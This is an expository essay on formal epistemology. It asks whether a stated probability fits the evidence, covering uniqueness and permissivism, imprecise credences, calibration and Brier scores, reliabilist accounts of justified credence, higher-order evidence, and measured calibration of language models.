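A second woman takes the test described at the beginning of this section. She went to her doctor because of symptoms that the disease can cause, so the population rate of 1 in 1,000 is not the right prior for her. She tests positive. How confident should she be that she has the disease?

To use Carnap's method, she would need a value of λ and a language that lists the properties relevant to illness. λ would hardly matter if she had thousands of records of similar patients, but which patients count as similar would still depend on the choice of properties.

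The principle of indifference requires a privileged way to divide up the possibilities. If she divides them into "has the disease" and "doesn't", her prior is 1/2 and the test brings it to 95%. If she instead treats ten diseases that cause her symptoms as equally probable, her prior is 1/10 and the test brings it to 69%.

The Principal Principle requires a known chance, but a patient who wonders whether she has a disease doesn't know the chance that she does. She already has it or doesn't, so on Lewis's understanding of chance, that chance is now 1 or 0, and she doesn't know which. She can look for the frequency of the disease among patients like her, but she must then choose between patients of her age, patients with her symptoms and patients with her family history, whose rates may all differ.

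Jon Williamson's norms can work with a range, provided that someone decides what the medical records establish. Suppose a patient tests positive for a disease, and the records establish that between 5% and 20% of patients with her symptoms have it. Given the positive test, the range becomes 51% to 83%. Williamson recommends that she equivocate on her whole evidence, which means adopting the credence in that range closest to 50%, so her credence should be 51%. If she had equivocated before the test, she would have started at 20%, and conditionalizing on the result would have taken her to 83%. So to accept 51%, she also has to accept his reasons for rejecting conditionalization.

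Timothy Williamson's theory would yield a number if the patient knew how plausible the disease was before any investigation, and Climenhaga's would if she could see how strongly her symptoms support it. Neither theory gives her a way to find this out without relying on her own judgment or her doctor's. Explanationists need a complete list of the conditions that might explain both the symptoms and the test result, and the probability of each, including the disease whose probability she wanted to know.

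## Can the same evidence fit more than one credence?

The second patient could reach 69% or 95% from the same symptoms and positive test, depending on how she divided up the possibilities beforehand. Perhaps at most one of these numbers fits her evidence, or perhaps both do.

The uniqueness thesis, as Schoenfield (2014) states it in *Permission to Believe*, is that for any body of evidence and any proposition, only one attitude toward the proposition is rational for someone with that evidence. The attitude can be a belief, a suspension of judgment or a credence such as 0.78. Permissivism is the denial of uniqueness. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* notes that a single case with two rational attitudes would refute uniqueness, since it is a claim about every case. Permissivists can therefore agree that some evidence makes only one attitude rational. For example, if a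 biased coin has landed heads on 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern, everyone who knows this should be very close to 83% confident of heads on the next toss.

### Two priors for one coin

Suppose Mira and Tom watch ten tosses of a coin that may be biased, and seven land heads. How confident should each be that the next toss will land heads?

Their answers depend on how they spread their confidence over the coin's possible chances of heads before the first toss. Statisticians often use a family of priors called Beta(a, b) for this. Mira starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats all chances from 0 to 1 alike, so she is 20% confident that the coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Tom starts with Beta(10, 10), which favours chances near one half, and he is 63% confident of the same thing. After h heads in n tosses, conditionalization gives a credence in heads on the next toss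 of

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

When a and b are equal, this is Carnap's formula with λ = a + b, so Mira's λ is 2 and Tom's is 20.

| Evidence | Mira, Beta(1, 1) | Tom, Beta(10, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 1/2 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 17/30 = 0.57 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 71/102 = 0.70 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 701/1,002 = 0.70 | 710/1,020 = 0.70 |

Mira and Tom are both coherent and both update correctly, but that doesn't show that the evidence fits both 0.67 and 0.57. Tom might have started with Mira's prior and already seen this coin land heads nine times and tails nine times, which would have given him Beta(10, 10). He would then have more evidence than she does, and a defender of uniqueness could accept both numbers. The example counts against uniqueness only if the two have the same total evidence and both priors are reasonable.

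Real disagreements raise the same difficulty. The philosopher Gideon Rosen observed that paleontologists who have studied the same findings disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and that they needn't be irrational to do so. Alvin Goldman pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence. Jurors, for example, hear the same testimony, but each brings a lifetime of other experience to it. Schoenfield answers that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that any paleontologist can read. Schoenfield adds that if small differences in background counted as relevant evidence, it would be hard to explain why we should trust a paleontologist over a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio. That reply works for irrelevant experience, but a paleontologist's training also includes years of seeing which kinds of hypothesis worked out, which is both relevant and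 hard to share.

Schoenfield also doubts that anything could make one precise number correct. Consider the proposition that there are more than 300 elephants. If uniqueness holds for credences, one real number is the right credence for her to have in it. General principles such as "infer the best explanation" don't determine that number, so it would have to be a basic, unexplained fact that this number is the right one. Similarly, there would have to be a minimum number of black ravens, such as 28, that someone must see before she may believe that all ravens are black. Someone like Timothy Williamson, who accepts evidential probabilities without explaining how to find them, could accept such facts. But needing so many of them counts against the view.

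### White's pills and Schoenfield's standards

The philosopher Roger White argues that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose some evidence permits a person to believe either a proposition or its negation. She could study the evidence and reach a conclusion. Or she could pick at random from two pills, one of which would make her believe the proposition and the other its negation. Studying the evidence seems the better way to reach the truth. But if both beliefs are equally rational, White asks, why should she think studying the evidence is any more likely than picking a pill to give her a true one?

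Schoenfield replies that what it is rational to believe depends partly on a person's epistemic standards, the methods the person uses to form attitudes from evidence and regards as a good guide to the truth. For a Bayesian, these standards are the person's prior. A pill that changed the person's belief but not their standards might give them a belief that their own standards count against. A pill that changed their standards would replace a method they trust with one they trust less. Either way, the person has a reason to study the evidence instead of taking the pill.

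We can make this more exact with the coin by giving each forecast a penalty equal to the squared difference between the credence and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. After 7 heads in 10, Mira expects an average penalty of 0.222 for her own credence of 0.67 and 0.232 for Tom's 0.57. Tom expects 0.246 for his and 0.256 for hers. Each expects to do slightly better with their own credence, so neither has any reason to let a pill determine which one they hold.

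White could ask why Mira should trust her own standards rather than Tom's. Schoenfield concedes that Mira has no reason independent of those standards, but adds that a defender of uniqueness has no such reason to trust her own either. Their positions aren't quite the same, because the defender of uniqueness thinks that people with other standards are making a mistake, whereas Mira admits that Tom is as rational as she is and still expects her own number to be closer to the truth. Mira's position is easier to accept when the numbers are 0.67 and 0.57 than when two people with the same evidence are a theist and an atheist.

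*On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* reconstructs White's arguments against the view that the same evidence could permit belief in a proposition or belief in its negation, and concludes that they fail. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *Plausible Permissivism*, argue that the usual motivations for uniqueness either misunderstand permissivism or assume what they are meant to prove. These replies remove an objection to permissivism, but they don't establish which standards are permissible. Anyone with coherent credences could give Mira's defence. A third observer who started with a Beta(1, 99) prior would be only 7% confident of heads after seeing seven heads in ten tosses, and she would expect that credence to be more accurate than either of the other observers' credences.

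### Subjective Bayesians and convergence

Strict subjective Bayesians don't regard that third observer as irrational. They require only that people have coherent credences and update them on the evidence by conditionalization. A credence of 7% is then a mistake if she got it by misapplying her prior, but not if it follows from that prior and the evidence. On this account, whether a credence fits the evidence depends partly on the thinker's prior.

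Most people would say that 7% fits seven heads in ten very badly. Subjectivists reply that such differences disappear as evidence accumulates, and some theorems support them. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved one of the best known in 1962. It applies to two people who update by conditionalization on the same growing stream of evidence and agree about which propositions concerning that stream have a probability of 0. Before the evidence comes in, each of them is certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will become as close as anyone likes. In the table, Mira's and Tom's credences differ by 0.10 after 10 tosses and by less than 0.004 after 1,000.

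The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. Mira and Tom need about 340 tosses, with 70% heads, before their credences are within 0.01 of each other. Someone who started with Beta(1,000, 1,000) would still have a credence of 0.57 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. Even a very long run doesn't force everyone to agree, because for any finite run of heads and tails and any number strictly between 0 and 1, some coherent prior gives that number as the credence in heads on the next toss.

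Its assumptions also matter. Someone who starts out certain that the coin is fair will always stay at 0.5, because she gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency that Mira and Tom consider possible. People can also share all the evidence available so far and still disagree widely. Suppose one person's prior strongly favours "all emeralds are green" and another's strongly favours "all emeralds are grue". Both hypotheses give the same probability to each green emerald examined before time T, so on the day before T the two people will disagree about emeralds first examined after T as much as they did at the start.

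Convergence therefore gives subjectivists a good account of why people agree about coins they have tossed thousands of times. It has little bearing on a patient with one test result, or on someone asked whether a particular war will break out next year. Both need a credence now, and that they would eventually agree with everyone else doesn't make their present credences fit the little evidence they have.

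### Evidence that may support only a range

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a number at all. In *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), the philosopher James M. Joyce compares urns that each hold ten balls, blue or green. A person knows that the first urn holds five of each. She knows nothing about how the second was chosen, so as far as she can tell, it holds anywhere from zero to ten blue balls. How confident should she be of drawing a blue ball from each?

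For the first urn the answer is plainly 0.5. A principle of indifference would give 0.5 for the second urn too, but her evidence doesn't settle whether to apply it to the possible numbers of blue balls or to the colour of each ball. If she then drew a blue ball and put it back, the first method would give her a credence of 0.70 and the second 0.55.

Joyce says the evidence about the two urns differs in specificity, which is how well evidence discriminates a proposition from its alternatives. Specificity is different from the weight of evidence, which is how much relevant evidence there is. Her evidence about the first urn excludes every chance of drawing blue except 0.5, while her evidence about the second excludes almost nothing. Joyce thinks she should respond to the second with an imprecise credence, which is a set of probability functions instead of a single one. The set should contain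 every function her evidence doesn't exclude. Her confidence in blue is then the whole range of values these functions give it, which is 0 to 1 for the second urn.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger on the street who pulls three objects from a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would seem strange to insist that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is 54%, or 18%, and better arithmetic or a faster computer wouldn't help. A range such as 10% to 80% looks like a better response to this kind of evidence, although Elga goes on to reject imprecise credences.

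When someone with an imprecise credence learns something, she conditionalizes every function in her set. If her set for Mira and Tom's coin contained only their two priors, her credences in heads would be 0.57 and 0.67 after ten tosses, and both would round to 0.70 after 1,000. But if she started with every Beta prior, her range would still run from near 0 to near 1 after 1,000 tosses, because the set would include priors so strong that the tosses would barely change them. To learn, she has to leave some priors out. One way is to admit only priors with a + b = 2, so that seven heads in ten give a range of 0.58 to 0.75. That fixes λ at 2, but the evidence doesn't determine λ for a range, just as it didn't for a single number.

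### White's coin and dilation

White also argues against imprecise credences, using a puzzle about a fair coin and a proposition that an observer has almost no evidence about, such as that the stranger's bag contains toothpaste. A friend who has looked inside the bag covers both faces of the coin, then writes "toothpaste" on one side and "no toothpaste" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "toothpaste" showing. If the observer knows all this, how confident should they be that it landed heads?

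Before the toss, his credence in heads was 0.5, and his credence in toothpaste ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. Now he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the next object is toothpaste, so his credences in the two must match. One function in his set gives toothpaste 0.8. It gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to "toothpaste and heads" and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to "no toothpaste and tails". These are the only two ways that "toothpaste" could be showing, so the function now gives heads 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. By the same calculation, the function that gave toothpaste 0.1 now gives heads 0.1. His credence in heads has spread from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.1 to 0.8, and this spreading is called dilation.

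If "no toothpaste" had been showing, the range would have been 0.2 to 0.9. So the observer could have predicted that his precise credence in heads would become a range whichever side he saw. White finds this absurd, since the observer knew the coin's chance of heads and seems to have learned nothing about how it landed.

Joyce and others defend dilation by arguing that the observer has learned something relevant to heads. If he had been exactly 80% confident of toothpaste beforehand, seeing that side of the coin should clearly have raised his credence in heads to 80%. If he had been exactly 10% confident, it should have lowered his credence in heads to 10%. The writing is irrelevant to heads only for someone who was exactly 50% confident of toothpaste, and the observer wasn't. He knows that he has evidence about the toss but can't tell whether it favors heads or tails. This makes dilation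 much less mysterious, though it still has awkward effects on what he should do.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's own argument starts from such decisions. Let H be any proposition for which someone's range is 10% to 80%. She cares only about money, and she knows in advance that she will be offered two bets on H, one right after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
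- Bet B: she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Accepting both guarantees her $5. Elga's premise is that a perfectly rational person would not reject both, because she can see that accepting both would leave her better off whatever happens. People with precise credences never need to reject both:

| Credence in H | Expected gain from Bet A | Expected gain from Bet B |
|---|---|---|
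| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 |
| 80% | −$5.00 | $10.00 |

Bet A is favourable below 60% and Bet B above 40%, so at least one is favourable at every credence. But with a range of 10% to 80%, some of her functions favour Bet A and others oppose it, and the same is true of Bet B. Plausibly, she may then turn down either bet, in which case she may turn down both.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this. She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%. But if her evidence is too unspecific to support a precise credence, it would be strange for it to require her to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Another proposal is that rejecting Bet A narrows her range to 60% to 80%, so she accepts Bet B. But she would then be changing her mind about H without any new evidence about it. A third proposal is that when she rejects Bet A, she plans to accept Bet B and must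 stick to that plan. Elga objects that once Bet A is gone, the consequences of Bet B are the same as if nobody had offered her Bet A. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, he thinks, a rule against breaking them is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. He objects similarly to the idea that each rejection is rational and only the sequence is not.

*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can choose rationally. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* also argues that Elga hasn't established his case. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that his argument doesn't work against the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expected gain. Someone who follows this rule and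 foresees her later choices will reason that if she accepts Bet A, she will go on to accept Bet B and be sure of $5. If she rejects Bet A, she will reject Bet B too and get nothing. She therefore accepts both bets.

Elga notes that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. White's coin provides an example. Suppose the observer owns a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads, and someone will offer him 40 cents for it. If he doesn't look at the coin, the ticket is worth 50 cents to him and he keeps it. If he looks, its worst-case value falls to 10 or 20 cents, depending on which side is showing, and he sells. He can foresee this, so he should be willing to pay up to 10 cents not to look.

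It's hard to say whether this is worse than insisting on a precise credence for the toothpaste. Elga argues that perfectly rational people have precise credences, but he doesn't claim that the evidence determines which ones. He points out that precision is compatible with permissivism, so 18% and 54% might both be allowed.

### Evidence that is conclusive but unreadable

In the toothpaste case, there is too little evidence to settle the question. In other cases, the thinker knows that her evidence settles the question but can't tell what the answer is. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) develops an example from the philosopher Jason Konek in which Amy is waiting for a package. She knows that it arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She also knows that the last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. She hasn't done the calculation,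 so she is 50% confident that the package arrived.

Amy knows how to multiply and subtract, so her evidence entails the last digit. She therefore believes that her evidence makes delivery either certain or impossible, not 50% probable. Philosophers use such cases to argue that a credence of 0.5 can't simply be a belief that one's evidence gives the proposition a probability of 0.5.

Lennertz keeps the idea that credences are thoughts about evidential probability by distinguishing believing a proposition from accepting it. People can accept something for a particular purpose without thinking it true, as when someone uses Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land. In another example, Zelda keeps calculating a restaurant tip and gets $45 half the time and $55 the rest. Because she is in a hurry, she settles on $50, which she knows is wrong. Amy likewise accepts a probability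 of 50% so that she can decide whether to ask a neighbour to fetch the package. Lennertz leaves open whether this acceptance is itself a credence or whether Amy only acts as if she had one.

This explains Amy's behaviour well, but it is less clear why she should accept 50% in particular. Zelda could have settled on $45 without doing much harm, whereas Amy would be making a mistake if she accepted 90%. Amy presumably gets 50% by treating the two answers about the digit as equally likely, but she knows her evidence doesn't support that middling probability either.

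The calculation is easy. The last digits of powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6. Dividing 82,589,933 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so this power of 2 ends in 2, the prime ends in 1, and the package arrived. Only a credence of 1 ever fitted Amy's evidence by the standard of ideal rationality that Sturgeon describes, but 50% was sensible by his everyday standard until she had a minute to think about it.

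### When a single stated number is a misfit

Suppose a forecaster who has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses of an unfamiliar coin states a probability of 57% for heads on the next toss. A defender of uniqueness can call this a misfit if she can justify 67% as the correct answer, which requires defending a particular prior. She can more easily criticize two forecasters who have the same total evidence but state 57% and 67%, because on her view at least one of them must be wrong, even if she doesn't know which.

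To object to a stated probability, a permissivist has to show that no reasonable standards lead to it. She will probably accept 57% and reject 7%, though for the latter she has to explain why a Beta(1, 99) prior is unreasonable. She can also object if a forecaster says 57% in the morning and 67% in the afternoon without learning anything or thinking further. Each number might be permissible, but as Schoenfield stresses, no single set of standards supports conflicting attitudes on the same evidence.

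A strict subjectivist can't call 57% a misfit without knowing the forecaster's prior. A forecaster who started from Beta(1, 1) updated incorrectly, but one who started from Beta(10, 10) did nothing wrong.

Someone who accepts imprecise credences can object to a number's precision as well as its size. If a person states 50% for both of Joyce's urns, the figure fits what she knows about the first but is too definite for what she knows about the second. Many questions require a single number, and it is unfair to criticize her for giving one if she had no choice. But a number outside the range her evidence supports, such as 95% for the toothpaste, still doesn't fit the evidence.

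With more tosses, these disagreements matter less. If the forecaster had seen 700 heads in 1,000 and still said 57%, Mira and Tom would both say 70%, and a range covering both their credences would be less than half a percentage point wide. Only a strict subjectivist could accept his 57%, and only if the forecaster had started with a prior like Beta(1,000, 1,000).

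## Does good calibration show that a probability fits the evidence?

A critic who says that 57% doesn't fit the evidence about a coin's next toss has to defend some prior, range or set of standards. People disagree about all of these, but they agree more easily about outcomes. Anyone with a record of a forecaster's past statements can count how many came true without taking a side on priors, and researchers usually test stated probabilities this way.

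### Calibration, expected calibration error and the Brier score

Hardly any forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so researchers measure how far each one falls short. The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the stated probabilities into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the proportion of claims that were true. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

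ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average stated probability in bin b − proportion true in bin b|

A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of bins can change the ECE.

The Brier score, proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, can be computed without bins. It averages the squared difference between probability and outcome, the same penalty used for Mira's and Tom's coin forecasts, so lower scores are better.

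Suppose 100 patients have a scan. Of the 50 with a positive result, 45 have a certain disease, and of the 50 with a negative result, 5 have it. Three doctors state probabilities for all of them:

| Stated after a positive scan | Stated after a negative scan | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

Half the patients have the disease, so the doctor who gives each of them a 50% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated. Her number would fit the evidence if nobody had scanned the patients, but their files contain the results, and 50% is 40 points too low for a patient with a positive scan. Similarly, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a language model that gave its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have an expected calibration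 error (ECE) of zero, even though its right and wrong answers would get identical scores.

The Brier score does penalize the doctor who ignores the scan. If a group of patients all get the number p, and a proportion f of them have the disease, their average penalty is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The left-hand part measures miscalibration. The right-hand part is small when nearly everyone in the group is ill or nearly everyone is healthy, so forecasters score better if they can tell patients apart. The doctor who says 50% for everyone scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The doctor who says 99% and 1% gets a lower and therefore better score, 0.0081 + 0.09 = 0.0981, even though she is the only one of the three who is miscalibrated.

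Even a doctor with a good Brier score can give probabilities that don't fit her evidence. Suppose a blood test would have perfectly separated the ill patients from the healthy ones. If nobody had done the test, the doctor's probabilities of 90% and 10% fitted her evidence. If the results were in the files but hadn't been read, her evidence supported very different numbers, even though her score would be the same 0.09.

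### When a fitting credence is miscalibrated

A credence can also fit the evidence and score badly. Suppose a doctor has thousands of past records in which 90% of patients with positive scans had the disease. Last month the scanner developed a fault that nobody has noticed, and only 30 of her latest 50 patients with positive scans are ill. She said 90% each time, as all her evidence supported. Her average penalty for these patients is 0.33, whereas a colleague who ignored the scan and said 50% each time would have averaged 0.25.

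Chance can have a similar effect when there are few cases. Even with a working scanner, the number of ill patients among 50 positives would vary, and about 97% of the time it would be from 41 to 49. A doctor who said 90% for each patient and found that 41 were ill would look overconfident by eight percentage points.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four forecasting agents built on language models predicted the tournament's 104 matches. All four were underconfident, meaning that their top picks were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. But favourites also won more often than the bookmaker's odds implied, so part of the error may come from one unusual tournament. Gemini had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.068, and Claude had the highest, at 0.116. But Gemini also had the worst Brier score, which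 covered the whole forecast for each match and not just the top pick.

### Reliabilist accounts of justified credence

*Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) sets out the simplest version of reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Vision in good light is reliable in this sense, unlike wishful thinking. But a credence of 0.5 is neither true nor false, so a reliabilist needs another measure of success for credences.

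Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, rejects calibration as the test of whether a credence fits the evidence, because forecasters like Aafira's neighbour, who state the long-run frequency every day and ignore the latest data, would pass it. Their average Brier scores would reveal the problem, but Tang objects to those scores for a different reason. Someone who sees what looks like the silhouette of a horse, and becomes fairly confident that it is one, may be responding perfectly to what he sees. Yet a process that produces middling credences can never have a perfect Brier score. Tang thinks both proposals fail because they take too little account of the evidence behind the credence.

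Tang's own account therefore begins with the ground of a credence, which is the evidence a person actually takes into account in forming it. A credence of x is justified if the objective probability of the proposition, given that the person has that ground, is about x. Tang understands this probability as a frequency across hypothetical cases.

Jeff Dunn instead assesses processes by all the credences they produce, both in the actual world and in situations that could easily have come about. A process is reliable if about 60% of its 0.6 credences are in true propositions, about 70% of its 0.7 credences are, and so on. Dunn offers this only as an account of reliability. In *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew considers what happens if it is also an account of justification.

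Anyone who applies Dunn's test must first say which process produced the credence. Suppose a doctor gives a patient with a positive scan a 50% chance of having the disease. The process is perfectly calibrated if it is "say 50% for every patient", but off by 40 points if it is "say 50% for every patient with a positive scan". Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it also arises for ordinary beliefs. One could describe the source of a belief about a dog outside as vision, as vision of a dog, or as vision of a living creature on a Tuesday afternoon.

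Pettigrew adapts a solution from Comesaña and describes the process by both the credence and its ground, as in *forming a credence of 0.9 in disease on the basis of a positive scan*. This process always produces the same number, so it is calibrated exactly when disease is present in about 90% of the nearby cases with that ground. The frequency of disease in those cases is what Tang means by the objective probability given the ground. With processes described this way, a credence meets Dunn's standard exactly when it meets Tang's.

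Nothing so far rules out the credence of the doctor who ignores the scan. She bases her 50% on how common the disease is, and her credence is right relative to that ground, as was that of the man who relied only on the numeral on ball 73. Tang's clause about larger bodies of evidence would exclude them both, but Pettigrew rejects that clause because of the die case. On his view, their credences fail only the test for propositional justification, which is based on total evidence.

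The unfinished draft *On Justified Credence* describes a credence that matches the right probability by accident. A student is nearly certain that a square with sides of length 4 has an area of 16, because she has confused area with perimeter and multiplied 4 by 4 sides. The length of the side entails the area, so the probability given her ground is 1. But her method would have given the wrong answer for sides of length 3 or 5. A reliabilist could respond by including her method in the description of the process, but this raises the generality problem again, because the reliabilist must then decide how broadly to describe the method.

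### Why match a frequency at all?

Pettigrew also asks why anyone should want credences that match objective probabilities. A credence could match many other quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who have a credence in the proposition. He calls the lack of an explanation the Connection Problem.

Saying that calibration is valuable for its own sake doesn't help. Someone who gives 0.5 to every proposition she considers and to its negation is always perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of those propositions are true. Someone whose only credences are 0.99 in one truth and 0.01 in its negation is not calibrated, though she is far closer to the truth.

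Pettigrew's solution is to start with accuracy and derive the match. A credence is justified, on his view, if no other credence has a noticeably higher expected accuracy, where the objective probabilities given the person's ground determine the expectation. Take a patient with a positive scan, so that the probability of disease is 0.9. The expected Brier penalty for a credence of x is

0.9(1 − x)² + 0.1x²

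This is lowest at x = 0.9, where it is 0.09, compared with 0.25 at x = 0.5 and 0.098 at x = 0.99. The same holds for any "strictly proper" measure of accuracy, meaning one on which the expected score is best when the credence equals the probability used to calculate it. So a person who wants accurate credences has a reason to match the probability, and calibration is a by-product.

This is a better explanation than Dunn's or Tang's, but all three accounts disagree with evidentialists about the doctor with the faulty scanner. If the nearby cases have the same fault, the objective probability of disease given a positive scan is now 0.6, and her credence of 0.9 is unjustified. On Feldman and Conee's view it is justified, because she has no evidence of a fault. A reliabilist could instead count cases where conditions are normal, an option Beddor describes. Scanners normally work, so 0.9 would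 be justified. But 0.9 is no longer the frequency of disease among her own patients with positive scans, so justification would no longer depend on her actual record.

### Breaking the Bayesian rules

The accounts also leave out how a person's credences relate to each other. In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor objects that on Dunn's, Tang's and Pettigrew's accounts, a person's credences can be fully justified even if they violate Bayesian norms. For example, the man with ball 73 might have a credence of 0.5 that the ball is white, based on the numeral, and a credence of 0.02 that it is not white, based on its colour. Each credence is about right given its basis, but they add up to 0.52 when they should add up to 1.

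The objection is weaker against Pettigrew's test for propositional justification. On a single body of evidence, the probabilities of a proposition and its negation do add up to 1, so credences that match them are at least roughly coherent.

Beddor's own proposal applies reliability to a person's prior (her starting credences), which is justified only if its average accuracy is high enough across situations relevantly like hers. Suppose there are two such situations, one rainy and one sunny. With accuracy defined as 1 minus the Brier penalty, a credence of 0.9 in rain has an average accuracy of 0.59 and a credence of 0.2 has 0.66. The best credence is 0.5, the fraction of the situations where it rains. Beddor proves that for any finite set of situations, spreading confidence equally over them has the highest average accuracy. That distribution is coherent, so an incoherent set of credences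 always scores lower.

If Beddor is right, facts about the world can partly determine which priors are justified, whereas Carnap wanted logic to determine this. In a world like ours, most unexamined emeralds are green, so a prior that favours "grue" scores badly. But a person may have no way to tell whether her own prior is justified. On Beddor's view, the ideal prior for a patient with unusual symptoms is the fraction of relevantly similar situations in which she has the disease, and she would still have to find out which situations those are.

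### When the track record is part of the evidence

Suppose the doctor finally learns that only 120 of the last 200 patients she gave a 90% chance of being ill were ill. Then 90% no longer fits her evidence about what a positive scan now indicates, and she should say about 60%.

The record is higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, notes that philosophers use the term both for evidence about how reliable someone's responses are and for evidence about what her evidence supports. The doctor's case is easy because her confidence always rested on a frequency, and the record corrects it. It is much harder to say what someone should do when her original evidence is conclusive and only her reasoning is in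 doubt.

Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* retells a case from Adam Elga in which a pilot works out that he has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then he is reminded that he has hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that often impairs a pilot's reasoning without his noticing. Pilots in that condition reach the correct conclusion only 50% of the time. Suppose his calculation is correct, as it is in a similar case from the philosopher Declan Smithies. How confident should he be that he will make it?

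*Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* defends calibrationism, the view that people should align their credences with their degree of reliability. In its simplest form, the view implies that the pilot should be 50% confident in his result. He can't use his calculation to show that he is in the half who got it right, because a pilot who had made a mistake would find his own calculation just as convincing. If every pilot with hypoxia trusted his result, half of them would be wrong.

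On the other hand, hypoxia does not change how much fuel is in the tank. The pilot's figures for fuel, distance and consumption leave no doubt that he has enough, and he has recognized this. A credence of 50% seems to ignore this evidence. A single figure for reliability also does not distinguish a pilot with fuel for another thousand miles from one with fuel for ten. Ye accepts that traditional calibrationism has difficulties and proposes a different version.

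The pilot might try to respect both kinds of evidence separately, by remaining nearly certain about the fuel while doubting that his evidence supports this. He would then fly on, confident in a conclusion that he thought he might have no good reason to believe. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, observe that taking both kinds of evidence at face value seems to lead to this kind of irrational incoherence.

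Sturgeon's distinction between ideal and everyday rationality helps a little. An ideally rational pilot would be certain of the arithmetic, just as an ideal thinker would be certain that Amy's package had arrived. A real pilot must rely on an ability he has strong reason to distrust, and he would be reckless not to lower his confidence. It is less clear how far he should lower it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses an eyewitness who saw a murder at close range and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. She should presumably become less sure of her identification, but nobody has a general rule for weighing what she saw against the statistics.

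So a poor record can count against a credence's fit once the thinker knows about the record or has it among her evidence. Before that, the record shows at most that something went wrong, and the problem might be with the evidence.

### How well calibrated are language models?

Small models can be very badly calibrated. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested 15 freely available models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They used five sets of questions, five ways of wording the prompt, and 500 questions for each combination. They measured confidence in two ways: by the probability that the model assigned to its answer letter, and by asking it afterwards for a number. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question, their five main models did as follows:

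| Model | Accuracy | ECE of letter probability | ECE of stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

The stated probabilities were on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than the models' accuracy. Gemma was right about 16% of the time and typically gave probabilities well over 90%. These numbers very probably fit the evidence badly. Misleading evidence could in principle explain such a gap, as it did for the doctor with the broken scanner, but most questions on an academic test are unlikely to have come with strong evidence for a wrong answer.

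On easier tests, stated probabilities were often no worse calibrated than letter probabilities. The results also depended on how Karmakar and Chatterjee measured them. A letter's probability can be used raw or divided by the total for all the valid letters, and switching between these changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066 with the same model and questions. With one wording of the prompt, only 0.2% of Mistral's replies on a test of film-review sentiment contained a readable number.

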